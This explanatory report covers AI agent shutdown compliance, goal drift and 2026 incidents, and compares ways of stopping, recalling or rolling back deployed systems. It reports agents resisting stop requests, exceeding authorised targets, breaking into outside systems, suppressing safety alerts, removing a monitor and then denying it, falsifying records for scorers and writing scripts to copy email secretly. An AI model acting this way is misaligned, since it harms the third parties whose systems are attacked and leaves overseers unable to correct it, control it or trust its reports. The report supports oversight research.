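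Thorstad thinks the experiment supports only weak conclusions. It used a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model. When researchers at Google DeepMind clarified the instructions further, three leading models stopped resisting altogether, even when told that a more capable system would replace them.

A newer experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), addresses the objection about a single task. It cut off records of programming work at random points and inserted a request to stop. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. The experiment combined seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests.

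The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In recorded sessions of real developers' work, the figure was 1.4%. The researchers also ran a smaller version without the signature check, and one in which they hid a fake request in files that the model had to read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

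| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

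Some apparent resistance is reasonable doubt about who is asking. Without a signature, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests, but it also ignored almost all the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most genuine requests and most fakes, so anyone able to insert text into its files could have stopped it. With a signature to check, Fable 5 complied every time. Operators can add a signature check without changing the model.

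The check doesn't prevent every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, or roughly one failure of this kind in every 120 requests. If an operator had to stop 50 agents at once, and each independently ignored the request 1.4% of the time, there would be about an even chance that at least one carried on.

A supervisor who looked only for open refusals would also have missed many of the failures. When no check was available, in 77% of the non-compliant responses the agent neither refused nor asked for a delay, and just went on working.

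Biyani and colleagues measured only what a model answers, and an operator needs to know more than that. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop would score as fully compliant. A refusal also doesn't necessarily keep an agent running. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, points out that a model's output has an effect only if the surrounding program carries it out. Whoever controls that program may be able to stop the agent whatever the model answers.

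### Whether agents keep to their goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions as it works. An agent that has drifted may accept every explicit order and still need correction, because it is no longer doing the job its user gave it.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured drift by exposing agents to competing goals, or by having them pursue a different goal first as a means to an end. The runs could exceed 100,000 tokens. All the tested agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and the environment pushed them towards another goal.

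Newer agents seem better at resisting such pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, and recent ones mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. A company could cause the same failure by giving a better model an unfinished job along with its predecessor's records. Replacing a faulty agent may therefore not fix the problem unless somebody also cleans up those records.

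*Inherited Goal Drift* notes that models' inability to keep a goal for long currently limits the risk from deception. An agent that resisted every distraction would be more reliable if it had the right goal, but it would also be harder to correct if its goal were wrong.

### Whether agents stay within their authority

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra. The instructions for a simulated security exercise limited what Astra could attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra nevertheless completed an attack on software outside those limits in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

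AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the figures describe the model's tendencies without that safeguard and don't predict how often customers would see this behavior. Unclear instructions may also explain part of the result, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI reworded the instructions to explicitly limit the exercise to a list of local components.

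Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking would be useful if a person answered, but in this test it only made Astra's actions look as if a person had approved them.

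OpenAI's own test ranks the two models in the opposite order. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

The two tests used different situations, so both results can be correct. OpenAI based its test on a failure it already knew about, and a model can stop making one kind of mistake while still making a related one. AISI also drew on earlier incidents, and warns that a full assessment would have to find failures no previous model had shown, which it calls an urgent and open technical question.

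### Models that recognise a test

Another possible explanation is that Astra recognised one of the tests. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results, and OpenAI's system card for Astra also says that awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests show.

The 29.2% could be too high or too low as an estimate of what Astra would do on real systems with the same safeguards off. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects to be checked, or worse because it concludes that the targets are imaginary and an attack can't hurt anyone. AISI thinks Astra might attempt such actions outside a simulation.

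Biyani and colleagues tried to measure how recognisable their tests were by asking two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. Tests built on the two benchmarks scored 0.95 and 0.98 on average. Those built on real developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. Tests built on real sessions were therefore harder to recognise, though the shutdown request itself made them more recognisable, since the same sessions had scored only 0.43 before it.

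With a suitable cutoff, the judges' scores correctly sorted about nine in ten transcripts from a separate collection into tests and real use. This casts doubt on whether the "weakly implausible" verdict on situational awareness still holds for newer models, at least for the ability to infer their situation. However, the researchers asked the judges directly whether each transcript came from a test. An agent busy with a task might never consider that question, or might consider it without changing its behaviour.

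### Why models resist

A model that doesn't comply may be pursuing a goal that shutdown would frustrate, or it may be following its task instructions too literally. The test itself can also produce the behaviour. These explanations call for different remedies. Clearer instructions should help with an over-literal model but are less dependable against a goal the model acquired in training.

Much of the shutdown evidence fits the over-literal explanation. Clearer instructions removed most of the resistance in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment. In *ShutdownMod*, models were most compliant when the request stated that the team had cancelled the task, which left them nothing to finish. A warning about the token budget sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. Kimi, for example, responded to an order to stop with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

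Some of the remaining failures result from the scoring. In 18.5% of the responses counted as failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but chose the option to postpone. These look more like mistakes with the controls than resistance. Uuk and colleagues also cite Summerfield and others, who compare research on AI scheming to the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers were too quick to see human-like thinking in their subjects.

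Other results are harder to explain in these ways. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still put the unfinished task first. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, more often when they knew other models were present. Trying to finish their own task doesn't obviously explain this. The researchers suggest the models may be repeating patterns from human data, in which people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

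In *ShutdownMod*, another AI system sorted the reasons models gave for not complying into categories, but as Biyani and colleagues stress, this doesn't establish a model's underlying motive. On SWE-bench Verified, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. The experiment gave models only ordinary tasks, so it provides no evidence about goals they may have acquired in training.

Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, argues that training is unlikely to produce the most dangerous kind of goal. Speaking for himself in an 80,000 Hours interview published in June 2026, he accepted that developers could easily train a model to be deceptive by accident. But reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, doesn't use year-long tasks. Shah said the tasks last "a week or a month at most". He thinks the natural prediction is that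 a model learns to get a high score within that period, by cheating if necessary, whereas taking over the world would serve only a much longer-term goal.

Shah says the models in existing demonstrations of scheming behave quite unlike a competent system with an ambitious goal of its own. In some demonstrations, the model seems to be playing an evil AI from science fiction. In others, it may be defending values its developers wanted it to have, such as refusing to help with harmful requests.

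Shah's argument is a good reason not to treat a refused shutdown as a first step towards takeover. It is less reassuring about controllability, because an agent that cares only about this week's score still has a reason to avoid interruption this week. The argument also depends on training tasks being short, and developers may lengthen them as agents take on longer work. Shah says only that short-term aims are the default prediction, and he knows of no argument that rules out deception learned on short tasks carrying over to long ones. He is not much reassured by the good behaviour of current models either, because people can still mostly follow their reasoning, and he worries about systems for which that is no longer true.

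### Why the worst cases may stay untested

Better experiments could settle some of these disputes, but Uuk and colleagues think that high external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties. A realistic test of autonomous replication, for example, would let an agent obtain real computing resources, evade real defenders and keep its copies running without help. If the agent succeeded, the test would cause the event it was meant to study. Responsible researchers therefore test parts of the process separately in closed environments, but these tests don't show whether a system could combine the parts.

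AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Researchers who respond by isolating their tests more strictly may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

Biyani and colleagues avoided part of this conflict by replaying records of real work and blocking any command the model tried to run. The method suits questions about a single decision, such as whether to stop, but it can't show what an agent would do over the following week if nobody blocked it. So far the researchers have tried it only on software work.

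It is therefore hard to tell from a lack of realistic evidence whether a dangerous ability is absent or merely too risky to test. Uuk and colleagues want regulators to take this into account instead of demanding equally mature evidence for every kind of risk. They also recommend monitoring and incident reporting after deployment, since real use supplies the conditions that experiments lack. But they warn that in the most severe cases, people may be unable to detect the incident, trace its cause or recover from it.

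## What has happened when AI agents went beyond their authority?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits people had set for them, at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI and on private computers. For several cases, the companies or outside investigators have published enough to show who noticed, how long the response took and which effects were permanent. The delays in the table run from the first known unauthorised action, so later findings may lengthen them.

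| Case (setting) | Began | Noticed | Stopped | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations (testing) | April | – | – | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents turn an internal software store into a message board (training and testing) | 12 May | About 26 May, by an OpenAI team (14 days) | 5 July, when OpenAI took the store offline (54 days) | 5 August |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | Mid-May | By June, by the wiki's moderators | – | Early September, by outside researchers |
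| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August, by OpenAI (54 days) | – | 10 September, to the government (84 days) |
| OpenAI's long-running model publishes a result against instructions (internal use) | Before 20 July | – | "Quickly", according to OpenAI | 20 July |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (testing) | 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI (9 days) | 12 to 13 July, as many runs ended | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
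| OpenAI agents take over parts of OpenAI's own systems (testing) | 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 UTC, by monitoring software | From 17:37 UTC (5½ hours after the alert) | 5 August |
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot (training) | 20 September | After about 15 minutes, by monitoring software | After about 2½ hours | September |
| OpenAI agent silences safety alerts (internal use) | 3 October | – | No automatic stop | 20 October (17 days) |
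| OpenAI agent removes a monitor (internal use) | By 6 October | 6 October | No automatic stop | 20 October (14 days) |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email secretly | A few weeks before disclosure | – | The agent never ran them | 18 November |
| Agents act against real targets in an AISI evaluation (testing) | – | – | Within an hour of detection | – |
| OpenClaw agent deletes a user's email (public use) | – | By the user, during the event | Not when the user told it to stop | – |

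### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach has the most detailed record. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI dated many of the agents' steps to the minute. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in a sandbox, an environment that OpenAI had sealed off from the internet. They could install tools from a shared internal store of software packages, and in May agents began leaving notes for one another there.

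OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times. Around 26 May, a team noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, security software raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Late on 4 July, the store broke down under the agents' activity, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents accessed the internet again a day later.

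So detection worked three times before the breach, but the later steps of a correction (understanding, judgement and authority) failed. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered, although responders had identified the board about a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

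The test contributed to the problem. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own trials, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents joined the board more often when they had more room to reason. Knowing both facts at the time would have helped staff decide which runs to watch most closely.

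### Who discovered the breach

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, from METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. A security team that took a day to respond would have been too late to prevent that.

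Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

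OpenAI didn't detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and learned of its part in it only through a separate incident. It didn't stop the attack either. METR's investigators found that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and they don't know why so many ended then. California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company failed to detect the attack on its own, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI rejects the lawsuit's accusations, but its own timeline supports this allegation.

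The Medicare case took even longer to surface. An OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines entered a portal of Australia's health service without permission and opened public and private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found the case 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. During those 30 days, the portal's owner apparently didn't know about the access, so it had no reason to check its systems or close the gap.

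Tests run before a model is used can miss such behaviour, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a barrier, so OpenAI's tests didn't cover what a model might do if it kept trying. OpenAI reports that the new model was told to post its result only on an internal channel, but spent an hour looking for a way to publish it outside the sandbox. OpenAI discovered this kind of failure during a limited internal trial.

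### From the alert to the stop

An agent may keep working for hours after somebody has noticed a problem. On 19 July, OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets (such as passwords and access keys), took control of a machine that hosted the software store, and created an administrator account. Every step of the takeover that OpenAI's timeline lists for that day came after the alert.

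By September, detection was much faster. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's monitoring system took about 15 minutes to flag the agent that had reached an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. Yet the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed. Most of the delay thus came from deciding to stop the run and then stopping it. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening. It also paused training of its most advanced models.

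The 15-minute figure may make the monitoring look better than it was. When OpenAI looked further, it found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, and its monitoring system had not given all of those cases the severity OpenAI expected. Some alerts counted as failed attempts because the agent didn't find the information it was looking for. But the agent had already sent requests to the outside service, and the rating should have depended on whether it had left the sandbox.

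AISI responded faster than OpenAI did in either case. Its agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, and AISI isolated the machines within an hour of detecting the problem. That is quick for an investigation, but an agent can do a lot in that time. The hour also excludes the time agents acted unobserved before detection.

Detecting a problem immediately is not always enough to stop it. In one case from ordinary public use, an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers, kept deleting a user's email after the user told it to stop. The user had noticed the problem while there was still email left to save, but at that point tried only to stop the agent by messaging it. Cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox would not have depended on its compliance.

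### What nobody could undo

*Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for companies that build products on its models, warns that an agent may have completed an action before the monitoring system identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. It advises companies to review any changes the agent has made.

OpenAI could repair most of the damage to its own systems, but this took a lot of work. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 folders that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then began to rebuild the whole group of machines. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the responsible family of models. On 29 July it found and shut down another version, so a company can evidently lose track of copies of a model even on its own computers.

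Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but it could not make the exposed information confidential again. The agents had downloaded four private collections of code and placed some private data in public areas of the platform, where other people could have copied it. According to Centrum.cz, California's complaint says that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences.

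The Romanian newspaper Gândul reports in *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* that OpenAI has identified at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it somewhere else. The users had agreed that OpenAI could train models on their data, but OpenAI accepts that this consent didn't justify what the agents did. It is still trying to have the images removed from other companies' systems.

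The long-running model's published result had more benign but equally permanent effects. The model had submitted a faster way to train a small language model to a public competition, and six later record-setting entries cite that submission. Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model, produced one of those entries after reading it. Harmful software could have spread in the same way. In the July disclosure, Anthropic said that a malicious software package from one of its models had run on 15 systems.

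### When agents weaken the monitoring

In October, OpenAI's agents interfered with monitoring while doing routine programming work inside the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent to search staff messages and told it not to post any. The agent first decided that this rule didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, then changed its mind and had them suppressed. The monitoring system kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

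In the other case, an agent had to adapt a program to match an existing example, with explicit orders never to disable monitoring. When it delegated the job to a second agent, it passed on the order in weaker words, and both agents then took the weaker version as permission to remove the monitor. When the user later asked the agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it falsely said no. Instructions can therefore become weaker as agents delegate work, and the user can't rely on an agent's account of whether it followed them.

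Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that triggers an immediate call to its security team, and no automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI also said it had seen several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring switched off, so the company was still monitoring the agent but not the work it had started.

Severity ratings affect how fast people respond, and people can easily set them too low when an action happens to do no damage. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's tasks, the new safeguards missed some actions, including a command to end every process the model was allowed to end. The command had no effect because it timed out, and OpenAI rated it low-severity. That rating fairly describes the outcome but is a poor guide to what the same command would do if it ran again.

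The October cases did little harm on their own. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that OpenAI listed no affected outside parties. But the cases weaken the evidence about everything else, because a company that relies on monitoring can't know what an unmonitored agent did. OpenAI has not established the cause. The agents may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may have a more specific tendency to avoid it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be a "benign" form of excessive persistence. To find the cause, OpenAI plans to compare how agents behave in matched situations and examine the models' internal activity. It has also updated the AI reviewer that checks its agents' actions, and plans to automatically shut down any work that lacks adequate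 monitoring.

OpenAI disclosed an event on 18 November that is just as hard to explain. After its context (the text it works from) was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that outsiders hide in text a model reads. If so, a safety measure caused the problem. The case also shows the value of checking what agents write as well as what they do, because a monitor that looked only for stolen email would have found nothing.

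### How much comfort to take from limited harm

OpenAI's main argument that the Hugging Face breach was unusual is that the agents lacked the protections it gives customers' agents. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments with the standard instructions and software of OpenAI's products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test fell by more than 99%. The AI reviewer that OpenAI recommends to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

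The limited harm in the other cases supports this argument. Australian authorities said the agent had accessed no individual's personal data. OpenAI said the agents that tried to get past protections on US government websites reached only public data. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact from its October cases. Models may also behave worse in tests than in real use. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being scored heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

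However, the October cases arose in internal use, under more safeguards than in July. OpenAI already required its AI reviewer for all internal use of Codex, its programming agent, and expected the reviewer to block attempts to get round security measures. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* points out that both models were already available to the public, so they were not experimental. A reviewer that recognises dangerous actions in July's records may still miss a harmful change that looks like routine programming.

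The harm was probably also limited by the agents' goal. OpenAI says that they were looking for solutions to their test, while METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score and had no use for most of what they accessed. An agent with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done far more damage before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

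In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for taking its long-running model out of use and describing the failures candidly. He accepts monitoring as an extra layer of defence, but not as a lasting solution for models that keep trying to get past their restrictions. He expects the underlying problem to return in a worse form if developers use such incidents only to patch individual symptoms. One of the people who investigated the breach with METR goes further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and calls the breach a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

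The record so far supports OpenAI's account of how severe the harm was better than it supports general confidence that such incidents will be detected. In the most serious case, the victim found the intrusion first, and in several others OpenAI either overlooked early signs or found the problem weeks later. These cases don't show that a more dangerous agent would escape notice, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI would catch one in time either.

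Much of the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The company limited METR's investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators didn't examine the earlier incidents in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems or how its staff handled the crisis. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says it disclosed in the report any redactions important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

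The two reports also seem to differ on whether agents succeeded in falsifying the records of their own actions, which matters for detection. Agents tried to do this on the assumption that an automatic scorer would read the records. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors receive. Both could be true if the investigators and the monitors worked from different records, but settling the matter would require an outside check of OpenAI's monitoring. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

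### Cases missing from the record

An incident becomes public only if somebody detects it, recognises it as a problem and decides to disclose it. The known cases therefore can't show how often agents exceed their authority.

A case can stay hidden even after people have noticed it, as happened with the German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used site about programming, over roughly two months. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent told others how to continue. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective eventually published the story. The agents were unusually easy to trace because roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and agents with neutral names might have passed for ordinary vandals.

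OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared. It then introduced a framework for reporting such behaviour and published six more cases in September. Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold cases. Any employee may propose a case for publication, but technical staff decide whether it appears.

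The six cases also add to the evidence of delays in detection and disclosure. In one, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The earliest known example dates from October 2025, but Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the date of discovery. The behaviour therefore went unrecognised for about seven months, and users didn't learn of it for almost four more. OpenAI cautioned that its reports describe individual instances and don't reflect how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

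The number of known cases is still rising. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and expects its review of about 50 petabytes of data to take months. Several of the organisations asked not to be named, and OpenAI is letting each one decide whether to go public. Inc. Russia reports that California's lawsuit refers to at least 80 incidents, most of them not previously public. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and some of its incidents may involve the organisations OpenAI has told.

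OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that all major developers face. This is a reasonable objection, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Most of the cases here come from OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that its agents are worse than others. AISI's figure of 10 runs out of 122, or about 8%, is closer to a real rate because AISI also counted the runs without incident, but it applies only to one kind of test.

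Selection also distorts the detection delays. Suppose a company's agents exceed their authority ten times, and the company finds five cases after one day each but has not found the other five. The average delay in the public record is one day, although half of the cases remain hidden. If the company then searches its old logs and finds a sixth case after 54 days, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, the average rises to almost ten days, which makes the company look much worse even though it has become better at finding failures.

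## Can a deployed system be stopped, recalled or rolled back?

Finding a failure only helps if somebody can then stop the agent. "Shutting it down" can mean five things. The operator may end the running program, withdraw the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems) or have the provider disable the model. People may also try to recall every copy of the model or undo what the agent has already done. The speeds in the table are approximate and are timed from the order to stop, not from the first sign of trouble.

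| Act | Who can do it | How fast | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a process | Whoever controls the computer or the program around the model | Seconds | Automatic restarts, and work the agent has passed to other programs |
| Withdrawing credentials | The owner of each account or system | Minutes for a known credential, days if staff have to search for others | Keys that nobody recorded, and access that another service holds separately |
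| Disabling a model at its provider | The company that hosts the model | Minutes to about a day | Copies on other computers, and ordinary software that the agent has set up |
| Recalling every copy | The developer, if it holds every copy; nobody, if the model is public | Days at best | Downloads, backups and forgotten versions |
| Undoing effects | The owner of whatever the agent changed | Hours to months, or never | Disclosure of secrets, use by third parties, missing backups |

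Operators can end an agent's process without the model's cooperation, because this stops the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this software the harness. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* objects that clever models may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch. This risk is a reason to keep the switch, and the records that show whether it worked, on systems the agent can't change.

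Stopping an agent also doesn't undo the damage it has already done. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was supposed to fix a routine bug. It instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Stopping the agent after the deletion could not have shortened the outage.

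### A delegated task that continues after the stop

Eurasia Review describes a military supply system in which a second agent kept changing shipments after the operator had suspended the first. The same problem can arise in a civilian system. Suppose an importer's logistics agent moves containers to faster ships when it expects delays. At 9:40 it gives a carrier's booking service a standing instruction to move one container every 15 minutes, along with a digital key that is valid for a day. At 10:05 the operator discovers that the agent's data on delays are wrong and ends its process. The screen correctly shows that the agent has stopped, but the booking service can keep moving containers because it still has the instruction and a valid key.

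The booking service is an ordinary program that runs without the agent, so it moves one container at 10:15 and another every 15 minutes after that. The carrier lets customers cancel for free within an hour of booking. If staff notice the changes at 13:05, the service will have moved 12 containers since the agent was stopped, and the importer can cancel only the last four for free.

To stop the service, the importer had to withdraw the key or cancel the standing instruction, and either step required a record of what the agent had delegated. Disabling the model at its provider would not have helped, because the booking service doesn't use the model. If the key had expired after an hour, the service would have moved two containers instead of 12.

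IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes security specialists who recommend expiring credentials. They also advise companies to keep an inventory of their agents and give each one its own identity, separate from that of the employee who launched it. The company can then withdraw one agent's access without locking out the employee. One drawback of expiring credentials is that a legitimate task that runs for days needs a new key each time the old one expires. If software renews the keys automatically, whoever shuts down the agent has to make sure the renewals stop too.

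### Why open-weight models have no central switch

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can refuse to answer customers' requests. An open-weight model is a set of files. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without contacting the developer, even on a computer with no internet connection. The developer can delete the files from its own site and publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install the correction, and it doesn't know how many copies exist. Withdrawing the licence gives the developer a legal claim against users it can identify, but doesn't stop the software from running.

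Some copies of an open-weight model can still be stopped. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people rent them from cloud companies, which can shut down the copies they run. Bollinger and colleagues note that today's most capable systems do their reasoning through a small number of cloud providers, so the connection to those providers is the most reliable place to detect a runaway agent. They add that outsiders can see less of an agent when its user runs part of it locally, and least when the user runs all of it. Outsiders also have fewer ways to stop an agent as more of it runs locally. If the user runs all of it, only the user and perhaps the owners of the systems it contacts can act.

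The cases that have alarmed Congress come from hosted models, which a company could switch off. In August, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, cited unauthorised hacking by closed-weight models as a reason for urgency, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). If an open-weight model with the same tendencies were in circulation, nobody could switch it off for every user.

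### Stops that companies have made

The clearest example of a rollback is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday as a quick remedy, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole process took roughly four days, even though OpenAI was willing to act, had an earlier version ready and controlled the computers running every copy. The fault was also unusually easy to notice, since millions of people were reading the model's answers. The rollback could not change decisions that users had already made on the model's advice.

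On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, and Anthropic then took its two most powerful models offline. According to an opinion article by Lieu, the government had concluded that the models' guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also reports that the controls temporarily blocked access to the new models. Claude Fable 5 was out of service for roughly 18 days. A government can evidently stop a hosted model if the company complies, even without a law written for the purpose. But the government was concerned about what people might do with the models, so the episode doesn't show how officials would find and stop an agent that was already acting on its own.

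OpenAI has also paused training twice. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, it announced a wider pause that covered training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It gave no end date and said it would resume once it was confident of having additional safeguards. As of early October, it had not announced an end to the pause.

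Both pauses show that a company can interrupt valuable work when it decides to, but not that it can stop everything at once. After the July breach, OpenAI at first overlooked one version of the models responsible. The September pause evidently didn't stop all internal use, since agents built on models already publicly available weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company has paused training, whereas customers notice immediately when a public model disappears.

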